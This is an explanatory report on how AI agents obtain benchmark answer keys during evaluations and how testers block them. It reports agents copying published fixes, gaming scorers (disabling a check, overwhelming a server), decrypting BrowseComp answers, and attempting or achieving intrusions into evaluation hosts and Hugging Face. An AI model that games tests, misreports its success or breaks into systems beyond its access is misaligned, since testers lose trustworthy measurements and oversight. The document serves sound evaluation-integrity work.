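# Protecting evaluation answer keys from AI agents that search for them

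## What an answer key is and how an agent can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as a web browser and a command line. AI companies, governments and independent testers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method, to measure what agents can do. Most benchmarks depend on an answer key, meaning whatever would let a solver pass without doing the task: the correct answers, hidden tests, a worked solution, a secret string, or the rule that generates the answers. Testers have to keep the key somewhere because they use it for scoring. An agent that can search the web and operate a computer can sometimes get the key, and its score then no longer measures the intended skill.

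Examination bodies have long dealt with stolen questions. Only some of their methods and vocabulary carry over to agents, because an agent can do things during a test that no human candidate could.

### From task to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual parts of a test. A task, or item, has defined inputs and criteria for success. The harness is the software that gives the agent its task, its tools and a working environment. The agent works until it reports that it is finished or runs out of time, and the harness keeps a transcript of its reasoning, actions and tool results. A scorer, which may be a program or another model, then checks the work against the answer key. Because agents behave differently from run to run, testers usually repeat each task several times.

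In a small coding task that Anthropic uses as an illustration, an agent must fix a login page that lets people in when the password field is empty. The harness starts an isolated environment with a copy of the code and gives the agent the instruction. The agent reads the login code, edits it and tries it out. In the simplest version, the scorer then runs two tests, one with an empty password and one with no password value, and the agent passes if the code rejects both.

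This task can have two answer keys, the tests and a reference solution. An agent that reads the tests learns exactly which inputs the scorer will try. A reference solution is a known fix that passes them. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task because it proves that the task is solvable and that the scorer works. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, as an instruction, an environment, a test suite and a reference solution. So the reference solution, the most complete form of the key, often exists for quality control, and the scorer may never need it during a run.

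In a flag-finding task, the agent proves that it has broken into a practice system by submitting a secret string called a flag. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark that takes its tasks from hacking competitions for humans, gives the agent a description, some starter files and sometimes a server to attack. In the version that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran, the scorer accepted any submission that contained the correct flag, regardless of capitalization, and allowed three tries.

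In an attack task, a captured flag proves success only if the agent could have got the flag nowhere else, because the scorer checks whether the agent has the right string, not where it came from. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of finding and repairing security flaws, describes success in attack tasks as self-certifying because the flag is proof on its own, which is true only under that condition.

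### Where the key sits

Keys turn up in five kinds of place:

- A published dataset. Researchers release questions and answers so that others can reproduce their results, often on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anyone who can reach the site can read the key.
- The agent's own environment. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that its agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had left within their reach. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, the project's stored history sometimes included the later fix. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite an odder case: KernelBench, a test of writing programs for graphics chips, left correct results in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them.
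- The scorer's machine, which holds the hidden tests or the reference flag. It may be separate from the agent's environment, but the two have to exchange something for scoring to happen at all.
- A rule that generates answers. Some coding benchmarks feed random inputs to the agent's program and to a correct reference program and compare the outputs. No list of answers exists in advance, yet whoever has the reference program can produce every answer.
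- The public record of how people solved the real problem. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from real projects, whose newer versions contain the repair. Competitors have posted walkthroughs of many Cybench challenges. A benchmark's designers can't take these pages down.

One key can sit in several of these places at once. A Cybench flag may be in the benchmark's files, on the scorer's machine and in someone's blog post, and guarding the files and the machine doesn't stop an agent from finding the post. To keep answers out of the public record, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues planted new flaws in real software, so that no published fix exists for them. They keep 150 of their 250 tasks private and check that the scorer rejects the old published patch.

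### Three ways to pass without the skill

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI defined evaluation cheating as "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement" by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how it works in practice. Their definition covers two kinds of invalid success. CAISI treats training contamination, an older problem, separately.

Training contamination means that the model's training data included test items or answers, so the model may recall an answer without using any tools. Runtime lookup means that the agent finds the answer during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution and that would not be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes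 three degrees: searches that return only a benchmark's web addresses, searches that return the question's wording or source, and searches that return the answer itself.

Runtime lookup and training contamination need different remedies. CAISI points out that an agent can look up answers at runtime even when a benchmark is newer than the model and so could not have leaked into its training data. Cutting off the internet blocks online lookup but doesn't stop a model from using answers it remembers from training.

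Grader gaming means getting a high score from an automated scorer without doing the intended task. On CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a particular known flaw in a server, but for some tasks the scorer checks only whether the server has stopped responding. Several models overwhelmed the server with traffic instead. On a coding task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, and it disabled the check instead. Neither method requires an answer key, but having one helps. An agent that has read the hidden tests can write code that satisfies only those tests, which is both lookup and grader gaming.

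CAISI went back through its old transcripts to see how often successes of these kinds had occurred.

| Benchmark | Invalid route | Share of runs that succeeded this way (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Runtime lookup | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Runtime lookup | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These numbers are small, but they are lower bounds, cover models from 2025 and earlier, and count only successful cheating. Attempts were much more common. Every model in the Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a flag from the wording of the challenge, but none succeeded.

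### Whose intent counts

NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement, so CAISI doesn't consider whether a model broke an explicit rule or understood that a shortcut was unwelcome. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or if the rules explicitly forbid it.

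CAISI's test seems better for interpreting a score. A tester wants to know how the agent will do on problems that nobody has solved yet, and a flag copied from a walkthrough gives no information about that, even if the agent copied it innocently. For example, CAISI's Cybench prompts did not tell models to avoid walkthroughs, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, so a model that fetched one broke no written rule. Successes obtained this way were still invalid, and counting them would also have penalised any model that guessed what the testers wanted and held back.

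A definition that depended on the model's intent would also be very hard to apply to the available records. AISI found that models often cheated without any visible reasoning about it, and that when asked, they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

The weakness of AISI's definition is that evaluators don't always know precisely what they intend. CAISI had forbidden agents on CVE-Bench to look up additional information about the flaw, then decided that downloading the software's source code was reasonable because human researchers do it too. If nobody has written down the intent, it can shift after the results come in. AISI's definition is also the natural one for the separate question of whether a model will stay within the limits people set for it.

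### Four levels of attacker

Protections differ mainly in how determined an agent they can withstand. It helps to sort agents into four levels by what they do during a run, although calling those at the first level "attackers" would overstate what they do.

1. The agent meets an answer by accident. It searches for information on the subject and lands on a page that contains the question and its solution. Wang and colleagues show an agent working through a medical question until it opened a homework-help page with the answer, at which point it dropped its own reasoning and adopted what it had found.
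2. The agent searches for the answer. It still treats the item as a single problem, but it looks for someone else's solution. In CAISI's transcripts, OpenAI's GPT-5 fetched Cybench walkthroughs and searched them for text in the format of a flag.
3. The agent works out which test it is in and goes after that test's key. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, where it decrypted the answer key, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).
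4. The agent attacks the host, meaning the machines that run the test or store its answers. AISI once set a task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alarm and leaked nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI agents went further and hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on a shared message board, as the evaluation group METR (2026) described.

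The levels describe behaviour, and one model can show several of them. AISI often saw multiple methods across an evaluation and sometimes within a single run. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and it suspects that training methods matter more. More capable models may still succeed more often. The only models that CAISI caught solving Cybench tasks from online solutions were o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newer and more capable ones it had tested, though there were only four cases. A low rate of attempts in today's model is therefore a weak reason to leave a key exposed to the next one.

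### What examinations add

An item pool is the stock of questions from which test designers build an exam. A test taker who knows an item or its answer beforehand has preknowledge, which *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* traces to either overexposed items or illicit access. Tests are usually vulnerable because they reuse items. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2016) studied a German entrance test for medical students that combined 40 new items with 40 old ones each year. Old items save money, have a known quality and make results comparable from year to year, but past candidates can memorise them and pass them on.

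To see what preknowledge does to a score, it helps to have a model of scores without it. Item response theory supplies a family of these. They give the probability of a correct answer from the solver's ability and the item's difficulty, and the simplest, the Rasch model, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success depends only on the difference between the agent's ability and the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if the agent's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below.

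Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted this model to eleven agents on their 250 repair tasks. On a task of median difficulty, it predicts a success rate of 77% for the top group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the bottom group. On the model's scale, the top group is 1.21 above that task's difficulty, the middle group is 0.45 above it and the bottom group is 0.32 below it.

Suppose a bottom-group agent takes 100 such tasks and has the key to 33 of them. It passes those 33 and 42% of the remaining 67, or about 28. Its total is about 61, which is what the middle group would score without any keys. The formula has no term for preknowledge, so the fit overestimates the agent's ability by 0.77 units. If most of the agents had the same leak, the fit would instead underestimate the difficulty of the leaked items.

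A third of the items on a test for humans can leak. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) analyses a professional licensing test whose organisers believed that 64 of the 170 items had leaked.

Such models are harder to fit to agents than to people. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the precision of an item's estimated difficulty depends mainly on the number of test takers, and that few distinct language models are available. The German entrance test had 920 candidates for 80 items in 2013, while the repair benchmark had eleven agents for 250 items.

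The bigger differences are in how the cheating works. A human candidate with preknowledge relies on memory, so when Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a leak, they marked only 90% of the cheaters' answers to leaked items as correct, to allow for forgetting. An agent that opens a key file can copy every answer exactly, including answers to items it hasn't reached yet. Agents also run in many copies. At CAISI's rate of 0.3%, a thousand Cybench runs would include about three successful lookups, and if the copies can leave messages for one another, one that finds the answers can share them with the rest.

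When an agent uses a tool to look something up, its transcript normally records the search, which the tester can then find. Testers don't have this advantage with a human candidate who memorised stolen questions and hands in only answers. Training contamination leaves no such trace either, so in that respect it is the closest equivalent to human preknowledge.

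## Looking up published answers during a test, and closing the routes

An agent can look up the answers to many benchmarks because people have already published them. It can find them online in papers, blogs and study sites, on dataset hosts such as Hugging Face, on code-hosting sites such as GitHub, and in package registries, from which programmers download ready-made software. Even without an internet connection, it can find answers in the project history bundled with a coding task or in files that someone left in its environment by mistake.

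### How often agents find the answers

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, tested three Perplexity search agents on questions from three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult academic questions, SimpleQA has short factual ones, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. The researchers logged the address of every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if an address contained the names of both Hugging Face and the benchmark. They flagged about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA.

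On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent scored more than 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, and another scored 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran them, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. On GPQA, agents had done no better on the flagged questions than on the rest, but one agent did worse on them after the block, an effect that the comparison between groups had missed.

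Losing 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by about half a point. That matters only when models' scores are close, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard. The leak rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues think this may be because the agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. A better search tool could raise the leak rate without any change in the model.

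Counting addresses is crude because a page can mention a benchmark without showing the answer, and answers also appear on pages that don't mention it. Wang and colleagues had a model judge whether each page an agent opened revealed the answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research opened such a page for 507 of 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter. The researchers had left out the shorter half of the questions, so the share for the whole benchmark may differ. On the more recent MedXpertQA, whose questions have had much less time to spread across study sites, the count was only 23 of 2,450.

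The leaked answers had a strong effect on individual questions. On MedMCQA, the agent had the right answer in 19% of cases when it reached a leaking page and in 79% one turn later, although the 19% is on the low side because the study counted turns with no answer as wrong. The effect on the total score was smaller: excluding the leaked questions lowers it from 87% to about 85%, and the agent scored 72% without web search. Most of the gain from searching therefore seems to have come from legitimate reading, provided the leaked questions were otherwise typical and the judge didn't miss many leaks.

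Scores can stay almost unchanged even when the leak rate is high. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. Its score rose only from 97% without web search to 99% with it, because it could already answer nearly all the questions.

When CAISI reviewed its old transcripts of coding tasks, it found very few cases of models looking up published answers. OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the code on 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and no other model passed a task that way. Claude Opus 4 looked at later entries in some projects' histories, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

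A study of a newer model had very different results. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, built an AI auditor to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The auditor saw the task and the transcript but not whether the run had passed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the agent retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. Across all 731 runs, it found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the bundled project history in 9%. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that exposed the hidden tests and the reference solution.

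Cursor then closed off the history and most of the network, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had originally passed about 637 of the 731 tasks, and if the audited runs were typical, it had copied the fix in 63% of those, or about 400. With the routes closed, it passed only about 100 fewer tasks, so it apparently could have solved the other 300 or so without copying. A rerun without access therefore gives a better idea of how much copying raised the score than an audit does, since an audit measures how often the agent copied.

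### Removing the project history

A software project's history stores every saved version of its files. To build a coding task, benchmark designers usually copy a whole project and set the visible files back to the version just before a fix. The later versions, including the fix, can stay in the copied history.

The AI company Poolside discovered this when the score of a model in training jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64% on SWE-bench Pro. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin recount in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the model had learned to look for the fix in the repository's history. They found the same leak in several related benchmarks.

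Testers can delete everything later than the task's starting point, but this is easy to do badly. A version history has named labels that point to particular versions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that deleting a label leaves the version itself in storage until a separate clean-up removes whatever no label leads to. If a tester deletes only the labels, an agent that looks beyond them can still find the fix.

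Clean-ups also miss whole groups of tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code that built the environments for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, removed later history only from Python projects. In the other projects, agents could take the fix's reference number from the task description and use it to find the fix in the history. Repairing a benchmark also doesn't repair the copies that testers have already downloaded. SWE-bench's maintainers fixed their environments, but Cursor was still using older ones.

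Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured how much this one route raises scores. They ran models on SWE-bench Pro in the public environments and again in cleaned copies, which had the same working files but no later history. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% in the cleaned copies. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost more than 3 points, and other models hardly changed. When the researchers told models to inspect the history, the gap grew to 17 points for one Qwen model and 21 for another. So a model whose score doesn't drop in a cleaned environment may just not have looked at the history in the public one.

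These results conflict with Cursor's in a revealing way. Cursor removed the whole history and most of the network, and yet the same models lost less:

| Benchmark | Model | What the testers closed | Points lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | Later history | 6.9 | Gupta and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | All history, most of the network | Under 1 | Jain |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 | Later history | 8.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |
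| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 | All history, most of the network | 1.6 to 5.1, depending on effort setting | Jain |

Closing more routes should lower a model's score at least as much, so something else must differ between the studies, most likely the prompts. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to act more by giving them targets such as 50 or more tool calls, and an agent that has to keep acting will explore more of its environment. Jain also saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

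This weakens Cursor's conclusion that newer, more sophisticated models look up fixes far more often. In Cursor's own setup, the trend is clear for the Claude models but absent for OpenAI's. But Opus 4.6, which appeared to look up almost no fixes there, lost nearly 7 points in another harness. Leak rates depend on the combination of model, prompt and harness, so a tester can't safely assume that a rate from another study applies to their own setup.

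There are two ways to do the clean-up properly. Superconductor, a software vendor, deletes the later versions and keeps everything from before the starting point, so agents can still use the history as an engineer would. Cursor replaces the whole history with a single snapshot and restores the original only for scoring. A snapshot is safer because a forgotten label can't expose the later versions, but it also removes the earlier history that agents could legitimately use.

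The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also uses a single snapshot, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It keeps the original history in a hidden folder inside the same environment because the scoring step needs it. This will stop an agent that looks only where a history is normally stored, but some agents search the whole disk and might find the folder.

### Blocking known sites

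A blocklist is a list of addresses that the harness refuses to open. Testers can add to it quickly, and the rest of the web stays usable. However, someone has to know where the answers are to block them.

Han and colleagues found open copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face. The official copies were behind an access request, but people who had access had posted open ones. Blocking the whole site cut off access to these copies but lowered total scores only modestly. The researchers point out that papers, blogs and mirror sites could still hold answers.

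Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had helped. Some of those pages were probably copies of the questions, but others may have been legitimate new sources. The filter relied on each page's recorded date, so undated pages could get past it. They recommend combining several filters and comparing the text of retrieved pages with the test questions, which can catch a copy at an address that nobody has listed.

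After Poolside removed the fixes from the project histories in its coding tasks, its agents looked for them on GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the harness needed it to install software and run the scorer, and agents had good reasons to read other projects' code there. The block still worked fairly well on the SWE-bench family, but agents then tried package registries, web archives and BitBucket, another code-hosting site. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

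CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses and warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive. What Poolside's agents did next is a reason to take that warning literally. A blocklist is good protection against an agent that comes across an answer by accident, but an agent that is looking for one will mostly just look elsewhere.

### Cutting off the network

The stricter approach is to refuse every connection except those on a short list. Cursor's strict harness relays the agent's connections through a proxy, which lets it fetch the software it needs from listed package registries and nothing else. This blocks access to dataset hosts, blogs, archives and code sites, including those the tester has never heard of.

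Package registries are the remaining gap. CAISI caught o3 installing the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair and then reading the repaired code. A proxy that allows a registry also allows this, unless it limits which versions the agent can get. A tester can serve only versions older than the fix, or install everything beforehand and block all connections. CAISI runs its coding tests fully offline, but its cybersecurity tests allow package installation and access to a few listed sites.

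Disconnecting an environment from the internet doesn't remove the information already in it. One of Cursor's tasks used a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The environment contained a later build of jq, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. The agent worked out that somebody had already fixed the bug and began looking for the fix. Cleaning an environment therefore includes checking the age of every installed program, which is tedious and easy to forget.

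Isolation also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In one of Gui's runs, a model recalled the repaired code from training, tried to download it to check, found that it had no connection, and worked out a fix from the code it had been given. Gui counts recall as honest work because the knowledge was in the model before the run began. But it is still training contamination, and only new tasks can deal with it.

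All this assumes that the barrier holds. OpenAI's agents broke through such a barrier in July 2026, and *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) puts agents that do this in a separate category.

Agents often search for answers even when there are none to find. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The tasks came from a private collection, the network was off, and Gui had deleted the later history and checked that nothing leaked. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, first in the history, then in the underlying storage and finally across the whole disk. Harder tasks tended to draw attempts from more models. Gui counts attempts broadly, so listing the programs installed on the machine can qualify, though engineers do that for ordinary reasons. Other cases are clearer, such as a transcript in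 which one model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied project.

The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which made essentially no attempts. Gui concludes that recent Claude models have stopped doing this, but in Cursor's test Opus 4.8 copied the fix in 63% of its successes. Blocked connections can't explain the contrast, because Gui would have recorded failed attempts too. Gui's agents could only read files and propose a plan, and they had different instructions, a different harness and unfamiliar tasks, any of which could have contributed. The result shows that Opus 4.8 can work on a hard bug without searching for the answer, but not that it will do so in another setup.

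In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba describes training runs for which it removed later project history from the tasks and turned off the network wherever a task didn't need it. The model still searched the project history in 21% of runs, but it passed only 57% of those, against 60% overall. In 4% of runs it got hold of material from an existing solution by some other means, and it passed 72% of those. These are only correlations, and models may search more on harder tasks. Still, they fit the idea that models keep trying a closed route long after it has stopped helping them.

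The habit of searching for answers can bias a score downwards. An agent that spends some of its limited time searching a disk that holds no answers has less time to fix the bug, so it may score lower in isolation than an equally skilled agent that starts on the bug immediately.

### What a lower score in isolation means

When a score falls after a tester closes the network, cheating may not explain the whole drop, because the agent has also lost tools that honest engineers use. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet most often to install software. On security tasks, they also read documentation and consulted a public database of factored numbers, a normal resource for cryptography puzzles. If the tester also cuts the code history to a single snapshot, the agent can no longer see when a faulty line appeared or why someone wrote it.

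Cursor's 14.1-point drop for Opus 4.8 therefore reflects the loss of both answers and tools. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions, which suggests that losing the tools accounts for little of the drop. The comparison is imperfect, because a newer model might make better use of documentation. The audit also suggests that the tools mattered little, because it found the agent copying fixes on far more tasks than would be needed to explain the drop.

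Gupta and colleagues used a cleaner design for the one route they studied. Their two environments differed only in the later history, which no engineer working on the bug at the time could have seen, so removing it is very unlikely to deprive an agent of a legitimate tool.

A tester who wants to close the network could measure how much the loss of online tools lowers scores by including tasks that have no published solution, such as the newly planted flaws that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use. The tester would run these tasks with and without a connection and subtract the difference in scores from the drop on the public tasks. The result would estimate how much looking up published answers had raised scores on the public tasks. The estimate would be rough, because it assumes that both sets of tasks depend on online tools to a similar degree.

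Even a mixed measurement can change how models compare. Cursor tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. Its own model, Composer 2.5, came ninth in the standard harness and last in the strict one. On SWE-bench Pro, its score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. The finding is more believable because Cursor had little to gain from publishing it, but the company has an interest in its alternative, a private benchmark called CursorBench.

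A ranking can also depend on the harness for reasons unrelated to leaks. After applying its fixes, CAIS measured 38.3% for GPT-5.4 mini in a plain command-line harness and 50.7% in OpenAI's own harness. Anyone who estimates a leak by comparing a score from one harness with a published score from another could easily mistake such a difference for cheating.

### Searching a fixed collection of pages

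Research agents need web pages to search, but not necessarily the live web. A tester can collect a large set of pages in advance, remove copies of the benchmark, and give every agent the same tool for searching the rest. BrowseComp-Plus does this for questions from BrowseComp.

Having agents search a fixed collection of pages has two advantages over filtering the live web. The tester can inspect the collection once, whereas new copies of the answers may appear on the live web at any time. Scores are also easier to compare, because a model tested in March and one tested in October search the same pages. Wang and colleagues recommend such a closed environment particularly for comparability, so that agents differ only in their model and how they reason.

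Choosing the pages is the hard part. The nearest evidence comes from Valyu Deep Research, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical paper database PubMed. Wang and colleagues found that it reached none of the answers to 100 MedQA questions, but 78% of the answers on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed papers. The curated sources excluded study sites but still included the documents the questions came from.

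Finding a question's source paper counts as a leak if the test is meant to measure medical reasoning, because the paper gives the answer away. If the test is meant to measure searching, finding the paper is the task, and a collection without it would make the question impossible. A fixed collection has to contain the evidence for each answer but not the question and answer side by side, and someone has to check that for every item.

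The collection also leaves out some of what makes real research difficult. Its pages go out of date, and an agent can't follow a link out of it or find evidence its builders hadn't thought of. A good score on a fixed collection is therefore decent evidence that an agent can find and combine documents, but weaker evidence of how well it will cope with the open web.

### When the web should stay open

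Sometimes testers want to measure what a model can do with the open web. Han and colleagues argue that people use search agents mainly to find current information and write research reports, so testers should prefer benchmarks designed for searching over exams meant for models without internet access. They attribute much of the trouble to giving search agents tests that weren't designed for searching. CAISI adds that full access may be the most realistic way to find the upper limit of what a model can do, since real attackers will have internet access.

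Some tasks also can't be solved without an internet connection. One Terminal-Bench task requires an agent to download a video of someone playing the text game Zork and extract the moves. An agent running GPT-5.4 looked for a list of the moves on a site for speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. Blocking web access would have prevented that search, but it would also have made the task impossible.

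It isn't always clear what counts as an answer. On a Terminal-Bench task to reconstruct a program that draws images by tracing rays of light, Poolside's agent found a well-known small program of the same kind on its author's website and used it for inspiration. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, since recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. Checking whether a newer version of a library already fixes a bug could be defended in the same way, since it is the sensible first step in ordinary work.

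If testers leave access open, they can still tell agents what is off limits. Poolside added a sentence to its prompts forbidding agents to take solutions from the web or the project history. In early tests on a model especially prone to copying, this reduced the copying but didn't end it. Angulo and colleagues refuse to count such instructions as a protection, because the test's integrity then depends on the agent obeying them. They are right when it comes to certifying a score, but the instruction is still useful because it makes it fair to mark a run as failed when the transcript shows that the agent ignored it.

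Angulo and colleagues also point out that a benchmark's designers can't guarantee that agents won't look up the answers, because that depends on the model, harness and internet connection used in each run. Testers need to report those settings with the score, but often they don't. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading the transcripts the others had posted.

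## Publishing answers in scrambled or marked form

A benchmark's designers can choose how they publish the answers, even though they can't control which sites a tester blocks. They can mark the files so that AI developers leave them out of training data, put them behind a sign-in page, scramble them, or publish only a kind of fingerprint of each answer. Most of these methods were meant to stop crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to collect training data.

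Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, proposed encrypting test data and posting the key alongside it. Crawlers generally won't look for the key and use it, so the readable text stays out of the training data. They assumed that AI developers also wanted clean test data and wouldn't try to cheat, and they left protection against adversaries to other researchers. Agents break this assumption because they can retrieve the answers even when the developer doesn't intend to cheat, a problem that was hard to foresee in 2023.

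### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in a benchmark's files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2018. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has a canary string in every task. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. Anyone can also prompt a finished model for the string, and a model that reproduces it was probably trained on a document containing it.

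Filtering works only if developers do it, and their record is poor. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) reports that GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could both reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, and that GPT-4-base also recalled large portions of the code for 4 of 19 tasks. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can also reproduce the string.

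*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the model's knowledge of the string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That goes further than the evidence, because people also quote the string in blog posts and forum discussions, where a model could have learned it without seeing any test items. GPT-4-base's recall of task code is much stronger evidence of training on benchmark data.

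Google searches its training data for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* objects that this misses pages where experts discuss an answer, as well as benchmarks Google didn't think of. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the method is stronger because it catches a question whether or not the string is there, but said they would still have used both. Using both seems right, since searching for a fixed string takes very little work.

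A canary can also reveal a leak from a private set. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same token in its public repository and on every unpublished item, then searches submitted transcripts for exact and near matches, since a model may reproduce a memorised token with a character changed. If a model reproduces the token but its developers never had access to the repository, the designers conclude that the private items leaked. But the repository is public, so it would be hard to show that a developer's crawler never visited it. A separate token for the private items would provide clearer evidence of a leak.

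Marking an answer file has no effect during a run, because an agent that opens a marked file can read it as easily as an unmarked one.

### Archives, published keys and access forms

The simplest version of the proposal by Jacovi and colleagues is a password-protected archive with the password posted beside it. The cipher can be weak as long as it garbles the text and needs a key. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawling systems unpack compressed files automatically. Jacovi and colleagues also recommended a licence that forbids distributing altered versions, so that nobody reposts the data unscrambled, and asked dataset hosts not to show test data in online previews.

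They call this encrypting "with a public key", meaning that the decryption key is public. The phrase can mislead, because public-key encryption normally lets anyone encrypt but only the holder of a private key decrypt.

The method was appealing because it took little work. The usual alternative was a leaderboard that kept the answers on a server and returned only scores, but somebody had to maintain it, and many researchers didn't bother to submit their models. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark designers, accepted either a canary string or encryption with a published key as good practice.

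An access form is a stronger barrier, because visitors have to sign in and accept conditions before downloading anything. It stops any crawler that respects sign-in pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the company's crawler doesn't access pages that need a password or a sign-in. However, people who get access can still post open copies, like the ones Han and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

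Users can also leak questions without meaning to. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a policy of never storing the questions of an access-controlled science benchmark. A check for leaked text before the data was published still got 5,669 hits in 198 files, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. Anyone who publishes transcripts from such a benchmark has this problem, but other researchers need the transcripts to check for cheating.

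Some benchmarks combine several barriers. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, has an access form, conditions for showing the answers to outside models during scoring, and a private set of questions. Its harness keeps the solutions encrypted on disk and decrypts them only in memory, so an agent that searched the disk would find scrambled text. This protects the solutions only if the agent can't also find the decryption key, which the harness needs for scoring.

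### How Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the BrowseComp answers

OpenAI published the questions and answers of BrowseComp, its 1,266-question web-research benchmark, in scrambled form, along with the code to unscramble them. In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had used these to get the answers to two questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* gives a detailed account.

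Anthropic was running the model as a team of agents. A coordinating agent could only assign work to subagents, which could search the web, open pages and run code. In one case the team began with an honest search that took in about 30 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, across dozens of sites and twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to examine the question itself, which was so oddly specific that it looked like something from an exam or a benchmark.

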